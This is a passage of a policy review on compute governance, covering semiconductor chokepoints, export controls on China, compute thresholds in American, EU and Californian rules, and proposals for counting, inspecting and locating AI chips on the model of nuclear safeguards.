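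Their leading example was SWIFT, the Belgian service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials used its records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and the European Union.

Farrell and Newman added that a government needs jurisdiction over a hub to exploit it, which market shares don't show. In chipmaking, the most important hubs are outside the United States, so Washington needed the help of the Dutch government for ASML and the Taiwanese government for TSMC, or some way of pressing the companies directly. Khan had considered that if the Netherlands refused, the United States and Japan could restrict the deposition, etching and inspection machines that they dominated, which a fab needs in addition to ASML's scanners.

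The theory also distinguishes monitoring sales from blocking them, which the chip studies mostly didn't do. CSET wanted to know which exports to stop. But a company that sells nearly every machine of a certain kind also knows who bought them, and that information is useful even to a government that doesn't want to block the sales.

### American advantage and shared control

Nuclear safeguards are at least meant to apply common rules to many countries, while most of this research was about how the United States and its allies could stay ahead of China. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, began with how Washington could maintain its technological advantage, although Dafoe had written a research agenda about governing AI for the world a year earlier. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, the companion to the 2021 study, recommended keeping China dependent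 on imported chips and keeping important industries in friendly countries. Some researchers also had aims beyond competition. Khan and Mann hoped that controls would make AI increase "global stability", and Khan and Flynn wanted leverage over surveillance and human rights abuses. But none of the proposed controls would have limited which AI models an American company could train.

Some of the evidence supports a shared regime that holds every country to the same limit just as well as it supports restraining China. If a single company sells a few dozen EUV machines a year, anyone with its cooperation can know where they are. High costs and slow learning also make it difficult to build an unregistered advanced fab in any country.

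Export controls on China work because the essential suppliers are in countries allied with the United States. Under a shared regime, those countries would have to restrict their own companies, which have the most to lose, and accept inspection of some of their most valuable factories. China would have to believe that the rules were not meant to keep it behind. It would have reason to doubt this, because the leading studies of chokepoints had "competitive advantage" and "dependence" in their titles.

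Khan and Flynn's plan comes closest to serving both purposes, because it would have kept China supplied with chips for peaceful use while denying it the means to make them. Flynn had explained in a separate paper why governments should restrict equipment before chips. If they restricted chips first, the targeted countries would invest in their own factories, and the advantage would erode. Countries that could still buy the chips they needed would have less reason to invest. The exchange resembles the promise of civilian nuclear help in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but China would have had no treaty to rely on, only the exporters' continued goodwill. China had decided in 2014, well before any of these papers, to become a leader across the chip industry by 2030.

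Denying China chips as well as chipmaking equipment may speed up its effort to become self-sufficient. *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours the technology industry, argued that American restrictions had pushed China to build its own chip industry. ITIF particularly objected to the effective ban on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules, and noted that Nvidia had reported a loss of $5.5 billion. China had planned for self-sufficiency anyway, so ITIF's claim that the controls caused the effort is weaker than its claim that they gave Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers. If ITIF is even partly right, using the chokepoints for national advantage could reduce the supply-chain concentration that a later international agreement would need.

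CNAS (2026) takes the opposite view of sales to China, arguing that they add to computing power the Chinese Communist Party can use against American interests. With AI chips in short supply, it favours exporting them aggressively to allies while tightening controls on high-bandwidth memory. It also recommends location verification, or technical checks on where a chip is, to catch smugglers. A shared regime would need location verification too, including for American chips in American data centres.

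## Proposals to govern AI through compute, 2020 to 2022

The studies of the chip industry showed which suppliers a customer could not replace, but recommended little that governments should ask of those suppliers beyond not selling to China. Between 2020 and 2022, other researchers suggested controlling exports in a particular order, using powers the American government already had, measuring AI systems, and applying competition law to hardware companies. By 2022 the field had a name, "compute governance". Most of this work argued for its proposals without comparing chips to fissile material.

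### Equipment first, chips later

The earliest proposals responded to the American government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 told the Commerce Department to consider controls on emerging technologies, as Flynn notes, and the department asked for comments on AI that November. Matheny's letter of January 2019 was one of the replies. In February 2020, Flynn published a paper that considered each candidate in turn: software, algorithms, datasets, chips and chipmaking equipment.

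Equipment was the only candidate for which Flynn wanted substantial new controls. He called it "relatively easy to define, monitor, track, and control". The machines are rare, large and expensive, which makes them hard to steal or smuggle. Governments already restricted some of this equipment, usually licensing exports only of machines a generation or two behind the newest. Flynn observed that these restrictions had not led China to make much of its own equipment, probably because it was so difficult to make.

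Flynn expected the opposite for chips, citing the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight. After the US government stopped Intel from selling certain Xeon processors to Chinese supercomputing centres, China built TaihuLight with its own Sunway processors. It became the world's fastest supercomputer and held the title for two years. Flynn thought the controls had given Chinese chip designers experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that would otherwise have gone to Intel.

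The example is weaker than he suggests. The restriction dates from 2015 and mainly affected an upgrade to an older machine, Tianhe-2. China had already been developing Sunway processors for years, and one model powered a large supercomputer in 2011, so the controls did not start the programme, though they may have helped it.

Flynn would still have let governments refuse chips to particular customers, or for particular uses, that threatened security or human rights. He did not mention nuclear weapons in this argument, and his precedents all came from trade in computers.

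The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up, soon echoed Flynn's main recommendation. According to the law firm MassPoint PLLC, it recommended export controls to protect American and allied advantages in hardware, "in particular in semiconductor manufacturing equipment". In October 2022, the American government restricted advanced chips and equipment together, rather than in the order Flynn had proposed.

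### Powers the American government already had

In *AI Policy Levers*, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) listed ten powers the American government could use to influence AI without passing a new law, and ranked them by how likely the government was to use each one for national security. Research funding, limits on foreign investment and export controls came first because the government was already using all three. For example, it had blocked several Chinese attempts to buy American chipmakers, and a 2018 law had extended its reviews of foreign investment to some deals that gave the investor no control.

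The eight researchers acknowledged that the ranking rests on their own judgement, and they made no recommendations. The ranking is still useful because it shows how far AI had moved from the conditions in which these powers arose. The US government funded 65% of American research and development in 1960 and 24% in 2016. It spent $1.5 billion a year on semiconductor research, while American chip companies spent $38.7 billion in 2018. A government can attach conditions to work it funds, but the US government was funding little of the work in AI.

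The nuclear precedent in *AI Policy Levers* is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which knowledge about making nuclear weapons or their special materials is secret from the moment someone produces it. Fischer and colleagues put an AI version last among their ten policy levers. Many legal experts would consider it unconstitutional, and it would conflict with AI researchers' habit of openness. The paper did not propose treating chips as fissile material, and its discussion supports the case for governing hardware only indirectly, by showing how poorly American nuclear secrecy rules would transfer to algorithms.

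Fischer and colleagues' least successful forecast concerned the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. They found it "difficult to imagine why and how" the government would apply the act to AI, though they thought it might use the act to get custom chips made. In October 2023 President Biden used it to require information from AI companies about their largest models and computing clusters. Fischer and colleagues had partly allowed for this by calling use of the act unlikely unless security concerns rose substantially, which had happened by late 2023.

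### Measuring AI, and policing the companies that supply it

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI. They wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems' capabilities and their effects on society, and to pay outside groups for some of the work. One of their examples was counting research papers by country to compare their research strengths. They warned that without such measurement, companies would release harmful technology and governments would lack the means to respond.

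Testing a model can reveal a dangerous ability directly, but only once the model exists. The register of computing hardware that the *Malicious Use* report suggested in 2018 would show in advance who could train a large model, though not what any model can do. The two approaches complement each other, and only the register depends on chips being scarce. Governments have gone further with testing. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to examine advanced models, and several other countries followed.

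Haydn Belfield and the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua argued in *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that competition lawyers had neglected compute, even though it was essential to AI and its suppliers might have a great deal of market power. They also thought compute was a convenient "unit" for regulators, because it made breaches easier to detect and remedies easier to apply.

They looked at four parts of the law: merger control, abuse of a dominant position, state aid and cartels. Merger control had just helped stop a chip deal. Nvidia agreed in 2020 to buy Arm, whose designs many chipmakers license, but abandoned the purchase in February 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. A later version, Belfield's *Compute and Antitrust*, extended the analysis to companies that sell access to large models. The OECD has since described high barriers to entry, few suppliers at each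 level and growing cross-ownership throughout the AI supply chain.

But competition law and export control have different goals for the same industry. Competition authorities would normally welcome a second maker of extreme ultraviolet scanners or a third advanced foundry, but each new supplier would make it harder to control AI through a few suppliers, because another company would have to cooperate. Cartel law could get in the way more directly. If the large cloud companies agreed among themselves to refuse risky customers, they might be breaking it, so a government would probably need to order the refusals or exempt the companies from the law.

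### How compute governance got its name

The phrase "compute governance", which Flynn did not use in 2020, appears as a heading in *Some AI Governance Research Ideas* (Anderljung and Carlier, 2021), a list of research projects compiled at the Centre for the Governance of AI and dated 3 June 2021. Markus Anderljung wrote that part of the list and called compute "a very promising node for AI governance". He preferred it to talent, ideas and data because it takes up space and uses energy, which makes it easier to detect, and because its supply chain is concentrated. He added that powerful systems would probably need huge amounts of compute, especially if more compute reliably yields more capable AI, as the "scaling hypothesis" holds.

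Anderljung's work covered much more than keeping chips from China. One project examined compute funds, through which a government would give academics or safety researchers access to hardware. He asked why the government should not simply give them money. In another, cloud companies might check who their customers are, as banks must, and limit how much compute an unknown customer can use. The most ambitious idea came from unpublished work by Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge. Under Avin's "sliding scale", the more compute an organisation had, the more rules it would face. The largest users would have to report how they used it, lying would be a crime, and a regulator would make spot checks.

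Customers might move to a less demanding supplier. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud division stopped hosting Parler, a social network that people had used to organise the storming of the US Capitol, but it was back online within about a month. Anderljung concluded that rules in one country would drive customers elsewhere. The problem is probably smaller for AI, because many companies can host a website but few have thousands of AI chips to rent.

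His most accurate warning was that American policymakers, given the political mood, would overuse the chip bottleneck and so force China to build its own industry. He thought the government should use it sparingly, since much of its value lay in keeping countries dependent on each other and showing where chips went. The United States imposed broad controls in October 2022, sixteen months after his warning.

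Nuclear control appears once in this part of the list. Anderljung and Carlier ask what compute providers could learn from "analogous industries and technologies", and their examples include "controls of nuclear materials", DNA synthesis, social media and international finance. Two other projects on the list cover the influence of early Cold War nuclear strategists and the safety of China's nuclear arsenal, but neither connects these subjects to chips.

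Lennart Heim, an electrical engineer, gave the idea its first extended treatment in a four-part series, *Transformative AI and Compute*, written in 2021 as a research trial of about 300 hours. The third part, published on 14 October, introduced compute governance "as a subfield of AI governance". Heim argued that compute was governable because it needs buildings, sometimes as big as football fields, uses a great deal of electricity as well as water for cooling, and comes from a concentrated supply chain. He added that a few cloud companies owned much of the hardware, and that compute was easier to quantify than data or new algorithms.

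Heim also reported that people in AI governance, a small group, agreed more about compute than about most other subjects. They wanted to restrict access for less cautious developers but had not settled how. They had also not settled who would decide which developers were cautious, and a government might well judge that its own were. Heim took his comparison of compute with talent, ideas and data from Anderljung and Carlier, and both relied on CSET for the supply chain, so the three should not count as independent support for the same conclusion.

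*Transformative AI and Compute* compares AI research with high-energy physics, where equipment takes much of the budget, in discussing how universities would pay for AI research. It does not compare chips with nuclear material, but in a footnote Heim thought it "reasonable and somewhat likely" that governments would impose harsher export restrictions on AI hardware, and that they might legally classify it as a weapon within decades.

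The phrase "compute governance" was in use from mid-2021 and was becoming the usual name during 2022. By July 2022 the *Compute governance* page on the EA Forum, a discussion site popular with people in the field, defined the subject as governing access to computational resources and listed Heim's series as further reading. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute Reading List* divided the subject into monitoring, restricting and promoting access. Sastry and colleagues used much the same division in 2024, and cautioned that badly designed measures could harm privacy and concentrate power. In June 2023 the 80,000 Hours podcast titled an interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. Its introduction contrasted uranium with chips and machine-learning models, which it described as "absolutely everywhere".

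### Whether ordinary processors could replace AI chips

The Forum page took its definition from a March 2022 post, also published on the Alignment Forum. Most of these proposals relied on developers needing AI chips, because restricting the chips would not work otherwise. The post questioned this assumption by examining a method that seemed to let ordinary processors do the same job.

Anshumali Shrivastava's laboratory at Rice University had developed the method, called SLIDE. When a neural network processes an input, many of its units contribute nothing, but an AI chip does the arithmetic for all of them because it is built to perform many identical operations at once. SLIDE uses a search technique called locality-sensitive hashing to identify the units likely to respond, and calculates only those. In 2019 the laboratory reported that a server with 44 ordinary processor cores trained a network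 3.5 times faster than an Nvidia V100, then a leading AI chip. Later work with Intel raised this to as much as 7 times.

If this had worked for AI in general, the controls would have targeted the wrong chips. Ordinary processors are in offices and data centres everywhere, and anyone refused new ones can buy them second-hand. Existing supercomputers could also have been used for AI. The post estimated that Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer built from general-purpose processors, could reproduce AlphaGo Zero in under a week if the software carried over smoothly. Khan and Mann's finding that specialised chips were far more cost-effective for training would have mattered much less.

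The post itself gave reasons to doubt that this would happen. SLIDE helps only when few units respond to each input, and how many respond varies between kinds of network. One test behind the headline result assigned products to some 670,000 possible labels, which suits SLIDE because nearly all the labels are irrelevant to any one product. Nobody had shown that SLIDE would work across thousands of machines, and the 44-core system was no cheaper than the chip it beat. Other researchers had also been slow to adopt SLIDE, whereas the transformer had spread through the field within about three years.

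The doubts have held up so far, since the leading developers still train on AI chips in 2026. But the objection is right about one weakness, which is that a rule defining controlled chips by their design depends on how engineers currently build networks. The post did not discuss nuclear weapons.

### Scharre and Lamberth's conditions for arms control

All of these proposals leave open whether rival governments would agree to limit themselves. Scharre and Lamberth, of CNAS, took up that question for military AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (October 2022). They compared attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the present and asked what the successful ones had in common.

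Their answer has two parts. The first is desirability, which means how horrible or destabilising governments think a weapon is, weighed against how useful it is to them. Usefulness matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have largely given up chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons give their owners a decisive advantage. In 1139 the Church banned using the crossbow against Christians, but within decades it was in widespread use.

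The second is feasibility, which depends on four conditions:

- The rule has to be clear about what it forbids.
- Governments have to be able to comply with it in practice.
- They have to be able to check that others are complying.
- The fewer countries whose agreement is necessary, the better.

Complete bans are usually clearer than partial ones. A ban on all use of gas is easier to keep than a rule that allows bombing in some places but not others. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing cities until German aircraft hit central London by mistake. American and Soviet missile treaties worked for years despite very complicated rules. Scharre and Lamberth put this down to the treaties having only two parties and applying in peacetime. Governments kept to agreements mostly because they feared that others would respond in kind, and it made little difference whether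 an agreement was legally binding.

These conditions are sensible, but they explain the past more easily than they predict the future. Scharre and Lamberth already knew how each case had turned out, and this many factors can fit almost any outcome. They credit clarity for the success of the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, while admitting that the definitions contain difficult exceptions. They also stress that restraint can break down when circumstances change. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began leaving the land-mine treaty because they feared Russia.

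They accepted much of the claim that AI was too diffuse to control. They saw AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, so many countries would have to join any agreement, and an attempt to "bottle up" the technology itself was unlikely to succeed. A pledge of "no AI" in warfare would be like a nineteenth-century pledge of "no industrialization". But they argued that this ruled out only the broadest agreements. Governments of that period made rules about exploding bullets, poison gas, submarines and aircraft, all of which came from widely available chemistry and engineering. Some of these rules failed, but in their view not because the technology had spread. Submarines, for example, had to surface and warn a merchant ship before sinking it, which exposed them to attack.

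The industrial-age treaties are good evidence against the view that wide availability makes every limit impossible. They don't help anyone looking for a control point, because when they worked, they did so by forbidding particular weapons, and nobody tried to ration general technologies such as the internal combustion engine.

Scharre and Lamberth listed hardware as one of four ways to check compliance, which is otherwise difficult because a government can change a weapon's software as soon as inspectors leave. They suggested restricting specialised AI chips "through a nonproliferation regime" if such a regime could control the chips and the forbidden capability needed them. Governments might also limit large concentrations of compute if they could observe or track them. As a precedent, they cited the United States cutting Huawei off from advanced chips for 5G networks in 2020. The chips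 came from Taiwan, but the United States restricted the American equipment used to make them.

They were cautious about all of this because methods were getting more efficient and companies might stop paying for ever-larger training runs. They also could not tell whether the supply chain would become more or less concentrated, since export controls might keep it concentrated or drive the excluded countries to build their own. They seem to contradict themselves by doubting that governments can stop AI from spreading and then suggesting a way to do it. The two claims are compatible if they are about different systems. Limits on large-scale compute could affect only the models that take thousands of chips to train, not a drone that recognises vehicles, which may need a single cheap chip.

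The revised version of May 2023 makes that distinction much clearer. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* used the term compute governance and took account of the October 2022 controls. They now thought limiting large-scale compute could be "particularly effective" against the most advanced systems. They argued that limits might work even if some chips were smuggled, because a forbidden developer would need a great many of them. They also recognized that these limits would not stop trained models from spreading. Open equivalents had appeared 14 months after GPT-3 and 15 months after DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, and Meta's LLaMA model had leaked. They therefore suggested adding export controls on models trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

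Both versions often mention nuclear weapons, as an example of arms control with inspections and as weapons too useful to abolish, but neither compares chips with fissile material. The "closest historical analogy" in the 2022 paper is the militarisation of industrial technology around 1900.

### Compute thresholds in law

A threshold on training compute turned out to be the easiest of these ideas to write into law. It resembles Avin's sliding scale with a single step, since developers take on several special duties only when they cross the threshold.

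Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first prominent example. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their plans, their security for the model's weights and their safety test results. Owners of computing clusters also had to report them if their capacity reached 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak speed of 320,000 A100 chips.

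| Rule | Training threshold | What it requires | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| American executive order, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security | Duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 for the start of fines |
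| American export rule, January 2025 | 10^26 | Licences to export the weights of unpublished models; separately, licences for advanced AI chips and caps on how many some countries could import | The Trump administration dropped it in May 2025, before companies had to comply |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Published safety plans and incident reports | Took effect in January 2026 |

The January 2025 export rule was close to what Lamberth and Scharre had suggested. After that rule and the executive order were withdrawn, the United States had no general federal threshold of this kind, and the EU had the most demanding one. None of the four measures capped training. The export rule restricted chips, with licence requirements worldwide and caps for some countries, but those limits did not depend on the training threshold. Crossing a threshold creates duties, and under the EU's Act it creates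 only a presumption that a model poses "systemic risk", which the developer may contest. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

At the speed assumed earlier for an A100, reaching the European figure of 10^25 operations takes about 930,000 chip-days, and reaching the American figure of 10^26 takes 9.3 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about twice the European figure and a fifth of the American one, and that Grok 4 used five times the American one.

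Scharre and Lamberth had advised governments to base rules for a new technology on its purpose and to avoid technical details that might change. Their example was the 1899 ban on projectiles that spread poison gas, which Germany evaded in 1915 by releasing the gas from canisters. A compute threshold is such a technical detail. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a result that took 10^26 operations in October 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below even the European threshold. The EU's Act lets the Commission change its threshold for this reason. The alternative is to define dangerous abilities directly, which is closer to what matters but much harder to apply before anyone has trained the model.

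Other proposals have also had some success. In January 2024 the American government began piloting a national research resource that gives academics access to compute, much like the funds Anderljung discussed. The same month the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report large training runs, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Registers of hardware have made the least progress. *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, still asks governments to require reporting of hardware stockpiles, as well as AI capabilities and incidents. It warns that without such reporting a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

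## Whether chips could be counted and inspected like nuclear material

A register of hardware stockpiles relies on owners to report honestly unless somebody can check their entries. IAEA inspectors check nuclear declarations through accountancy, seals and cameras, and site visits. Each method has some counterpart for AI chips, and chips are in one respect easier to count than plutonium.

### Accountancy for chips

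Material accountancy subtracts the physically measured stock from the stock recorded in the books. Inspectors call the difference material unaccounted for, or MUF. In a plant that processes powders or liquids, it is rarely zero because every measurement has some error. A thief can exploit this by taking amounts small enough to pass for error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF". For separate items that inspectors can count, the difference should be exactly zero, and any other figure needs an explanation, according to the Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*. Chips are separate items with serial numbers, so an owner can't attribute a missing one to measurement error.

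An owner can still lie by selling chips and leaving them on the books, which only a physical check would reveal. It can also record working chips as scrap. The IAEA has the same worry about nuclear waste, because an operator can use unverified discards to make the material balance show any figure it wants.

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 9,000 A100 chips, receives 1,500 and ships out 500. It declares 10,000, but inspectors find only 9,838:

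(9,000 + 1,500 − 500) − 9,838 = 162.

At 40% of peak speed, 162 A100s could repeat GPT-3's training run in about six months. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the estimate for Grok 4, would need about 258,000 A100s running for the same length of time, nearly 26 times as many as the site declared.

Inspectors needn't look at every chip. The IAEA estimates the number of items to check as

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)),

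where N is the number of items, D is the number missing and β is the acceptable chance of finding nothing wrong. The table sets β at 10%. Its last column imagines that the whole world owns 10 million A100s and that inspectors can sample them as one stock.

| Missing chips | What they could do in about six months | Checks at a site with 10,000 | Checks in a world stock of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
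| 2 | Match GPT-3, after methods have improved threefold a year for four years | 6,838 | 6.8 million |
| 162 | Repeat GPT-3's original training run | 142 | About 141,000 |
| 258,000 | Train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Does not apply | 90 |

Counting chips is therefore a good way to catch someone diverting enough of them to build a leading model, but not to stop anyone from reproducing an old one. That takes only a handful of chips, and fewer each year as methods improve, so a worldwide system would have to detect very small losses.

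Electricity use would also make 258,000 chips hard to hide. An A100 of the larger type draws up to 400 watts, so that many would need over 100 megawatts before cooling. The 162 would need about 65 kilowatts, slightly less than the covert centrifuge plant that Physics Today imagined.

Accountancy also requires an accurate starting count. When the IAEA began inspecting a country's reactors, somebody usually knew roughly how much fuel had gone into them, but nobody has an equivalent list of the AI chips already sold.

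### What possession leaves out

If the seal on a container of nuclear material is intact and the camera recording shows nobody near it, inspectors can rely on last year's count instead of repeating it. This would also suit chips in a warehouse. On a working server, a seal can show that a chip hasn't left the building, but not what it has been computing.

Inspectors can learn more from uranium than from a chip, because they can measure uranium's enrichment. A plant that secretly makes weapons-grade uranium also tends to leave particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A chip that has trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that has modelled the climate. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that nuclear verification relies on measurements that independent experts can repeat, while AI has no accepted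 equivalent for spotting a harmful system before it does harm.

To learn what a chip has done, an inspector has to look at code, data or weights, which companies and armies least want to show. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the general problem that openness can prove compliance but also reveal weaknesses to a rival. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that hiding secrets from AI inspectors may lead to demands for more intrusive checks, because it leaves doubt about compliance that domestic opponents of an agreement can exploit.

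Fear of spying has also hindered arms inspections. The Soviet Union refused them for that reason in the arms talks of the early 1970s, but accepted them in 1987. AI inspections are unusual in how much an inspector could take away, since a copy of a model's weights is the whole product, whereas a few minutes spent measuring a missile doesn't give anyone enough information to build it.

### Two early proposals

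Before 2023 nobody had published a full scheme for tracking the world's AI chips, but two papers worked on parts of the problem.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) examined how AI developers could prove claims about their work. One obstacle was that they had no standard way to measure compute. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes much less hardware than one on 64-bit numbers, but both count equally in a simple tally of operations. Projects also mixed different kinds of chip or started from pretrained models. The paper recommended that at least one laboratory account in great detail for the computing power used in a single project, to find out whether others could do the same.

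An auditor with good figures might notice that an organisation had more computing power than it reported using on a project, and ask what the rest was for. This is close to material accountancy, except that it balances chip-hours instead of kilograms. A discrepancy would prove less, though, because chips can stand idle or break down, and an owner could plausibly say that this explained the missing hours.

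The paper's other hardware proposal concerned secure enclaves, isolated parts of a processor that protect data even from someone who has broken into the rest of the machine. iPhones use one to store face-recognition data. Ordinary processors had them by 2020, but specialised AI chips mostly did not. In one test on an ordinary processor, each pass through the training data took 12.9 minutes inside an enclave and 12.3 minutes without one, a difference of about 5%. Enclaves might one day guarantee that a model never leaves a particular chip if they are combined with remote attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about itself with a secret key.

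*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a CSET paper, dealt instead with drones and other weapons that might contain AI. Experts had often assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's software, which no army would allow. Mittelsteadt proposed letting the owner keep most of the weapon secret, with inspectors assuming that AI controlled the secret parts. Inspectors would examine only the components that mattered to the treaty, such as the one that fires the weapon, and trace where their commands came from. If the commands came from a secret part, the weapon would fail the inspection.

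Inspectors could also look for AI chips and check which components they were connected to. After the visit, a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code) would help show whether the software was still the same. A monitor might detect the faint radiation that running electronics give off and flag unfamiliar patterns.

Mittelsteadt described these as possibilities that engineers still had to test. The idea of showing an inspector just enough to settle one point reappeared in the first designs for data centres, though it is not a way to count a country's chips.

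### Baker's study of nuclear inspection

Two researchers published those designs in early 2023. They cited each other, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviewed how inspection had worked under treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet missiles, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest widely used inspection system had no known major failure. This record is encouraging but limited, because there had been few known attempts at serious cheating and undiscovered violations would not appear in it.

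The failures came from weaker systems. Baker found no case of a state trying to take a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and others built secret sites instead. The IAEA investigated what proved to be undeclared facilities in four countries. Tips from intelligence agencies were the main prompt in three of them, and in the fourth, Iraq, inspectors had special powers after its defeat in the Gulf War. If chips followed this pattern, the weak point would be undeclared data centres, and an international inspectorate would depend on national spies and satellites to find them.

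Baker then sketched how inspectors might verify a country's chip accounts, using methods that mostly have nuclear precedents:

- At fabs, instruments on the machines would record output, and inspectors would compare it with purchases of materials and watch the exits for undeclared shipments.
- At data centres, inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Owners would have to keep new chips for a minimum period, so that they couldn't claim to have just shipped whichever ones the inspectors chose.
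- When chips wore out, inspectors would watch their destruction, which deals with the false-scrap trick.
- Elsewhere, satellites and purchasing records might reveal a hidden site, and inspectors could demand to visit it.

The precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory is mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union sent monitors to live beside each other's missile plants and check what came out. A later treaty dropped the practice, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It might be more useful at chip fabs, since there are few advanced ones and chips are easier to carry off than missiles, though the chips' portability would also make the monitors' job harder.

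Baker roughly estimates that the direct costs of inspection would be lower than the IAEA's or "roughly similar", meaning less than ten times as high. This comparison excludes the cost of redesigning chips. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 field inspections a year in 2019 and 2020, and estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000.

Baker concluded that, with preparation, the foreseeable verification problems would be no worse than those governments had managed in nuclear arms control. The difficult part is the preparation, which includes developing a way to check what chips are doing without exposing secrets, at an acceptable price. No such method was ready. Baker also advised starting with a limited system that governments could expand, as they had done with nuclear inspections. The chip accounts were an illustration rather than a policy proposal.

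### Shavit's design for checking use

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) tried to supply the missing inspection method, with measures on the chip, in the data centre and along the supply chain.

At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the piece of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep the copy, and the chip would log a hash of it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but the owner can't later produce a different copy that matches the hash.

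The owner would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and a series of saved weights. Inspectors would check that the training described in the transcript produces the logged copy. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so they would rerun only a few short stretches, starting each from one set of saved weights and checking whether training produced roughly the next set. They would do this on a small cluster that both sides trusted and that had no outside connection. The inspectors would learn whether the run broke the rules, but they would not see the data or the weights.

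Governments would also keep a directory of who owned each chip, starting at the fab. Without it, a developer could train on chips that inspectors didn't know existed.

Inspectors would physically examine a random sample of chips, partly because a determined owner with unlimited access can defeat a chip's security, but probably not without leaving damage. For a training run spread over a year, the number of chips to examine in that year is

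n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q), where q = (H / aTC)(1 − e^(−fm)).

Here p is the desired chance of catching the run, H is the run's size in FLOP, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, T is 365 days and C is the number of chips the owner has. H/(aT) is the number of chips the run needs to finish in T days, and dividing by C gives their share of the owner's stock. The last bracket is the chance that a chip has logged something during the inspectors' monitoring period of m days, if it logs f times a day on average.

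Shavit assumed one log every ten days, a monitoring period of 30 days and a 90% chance of detecting the training run. GPT-3's training run would occupy ten H100s (Nvidia's successor to the A100) for a year at full speed. If the owner had 100,000 H100s, inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 to detect it. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, they would have to examine only about 60.

He also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. Assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 checks per inspector per year, he arrived at 232. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. On the same assumptions, catching a run the size of GPT-3's would take about 7,300. Smaller runs are therefore harder to catch by monitoring chip use, as they are by counting chips.

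Shavit acknowledged several unsolved problems. No secure method for checking transcripts existed yet, and other researchers had already fooled the most similar methods. Chips could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computation, so owners would have to exempt some chips. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in circulation, many without the necessary security features, and governments might never find some of them. Once somebody had trained a forbidden model, the system could do nothing about copies of it. A working inspectorate was still a long way off, and the paper is best read as a useful list of engineering problems whose solution would be enough to create one.

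### Location checks in 2025 and 2026

The first part anyone built was much simpler and was meant to enforce American export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a location check in which a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, which replies with a signed proof of its identity. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and closer in practice because signals are slower in cables. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem nearer. Engineers had demonstrated the method on H100s by 2025.

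Nvidia developed its own chip location software that year. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that customers could choose whether to install it and that it was designed first for the Blackwell generation of chips. China's internet regulator asked Nvidia whether such features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, and Nvidia denied that they could. An international regime would face the same suspicion if chips reported to their maker, because Nvidia is subject to American law.

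The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The same month, the American chip industry's association called the act's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, later said that Nvidia's staff had told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet the requirements. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports his account, which Nvidia has not confirmed. The act would also accept site inspections or sworn statements, which are easier to get around than a signal from the chip.

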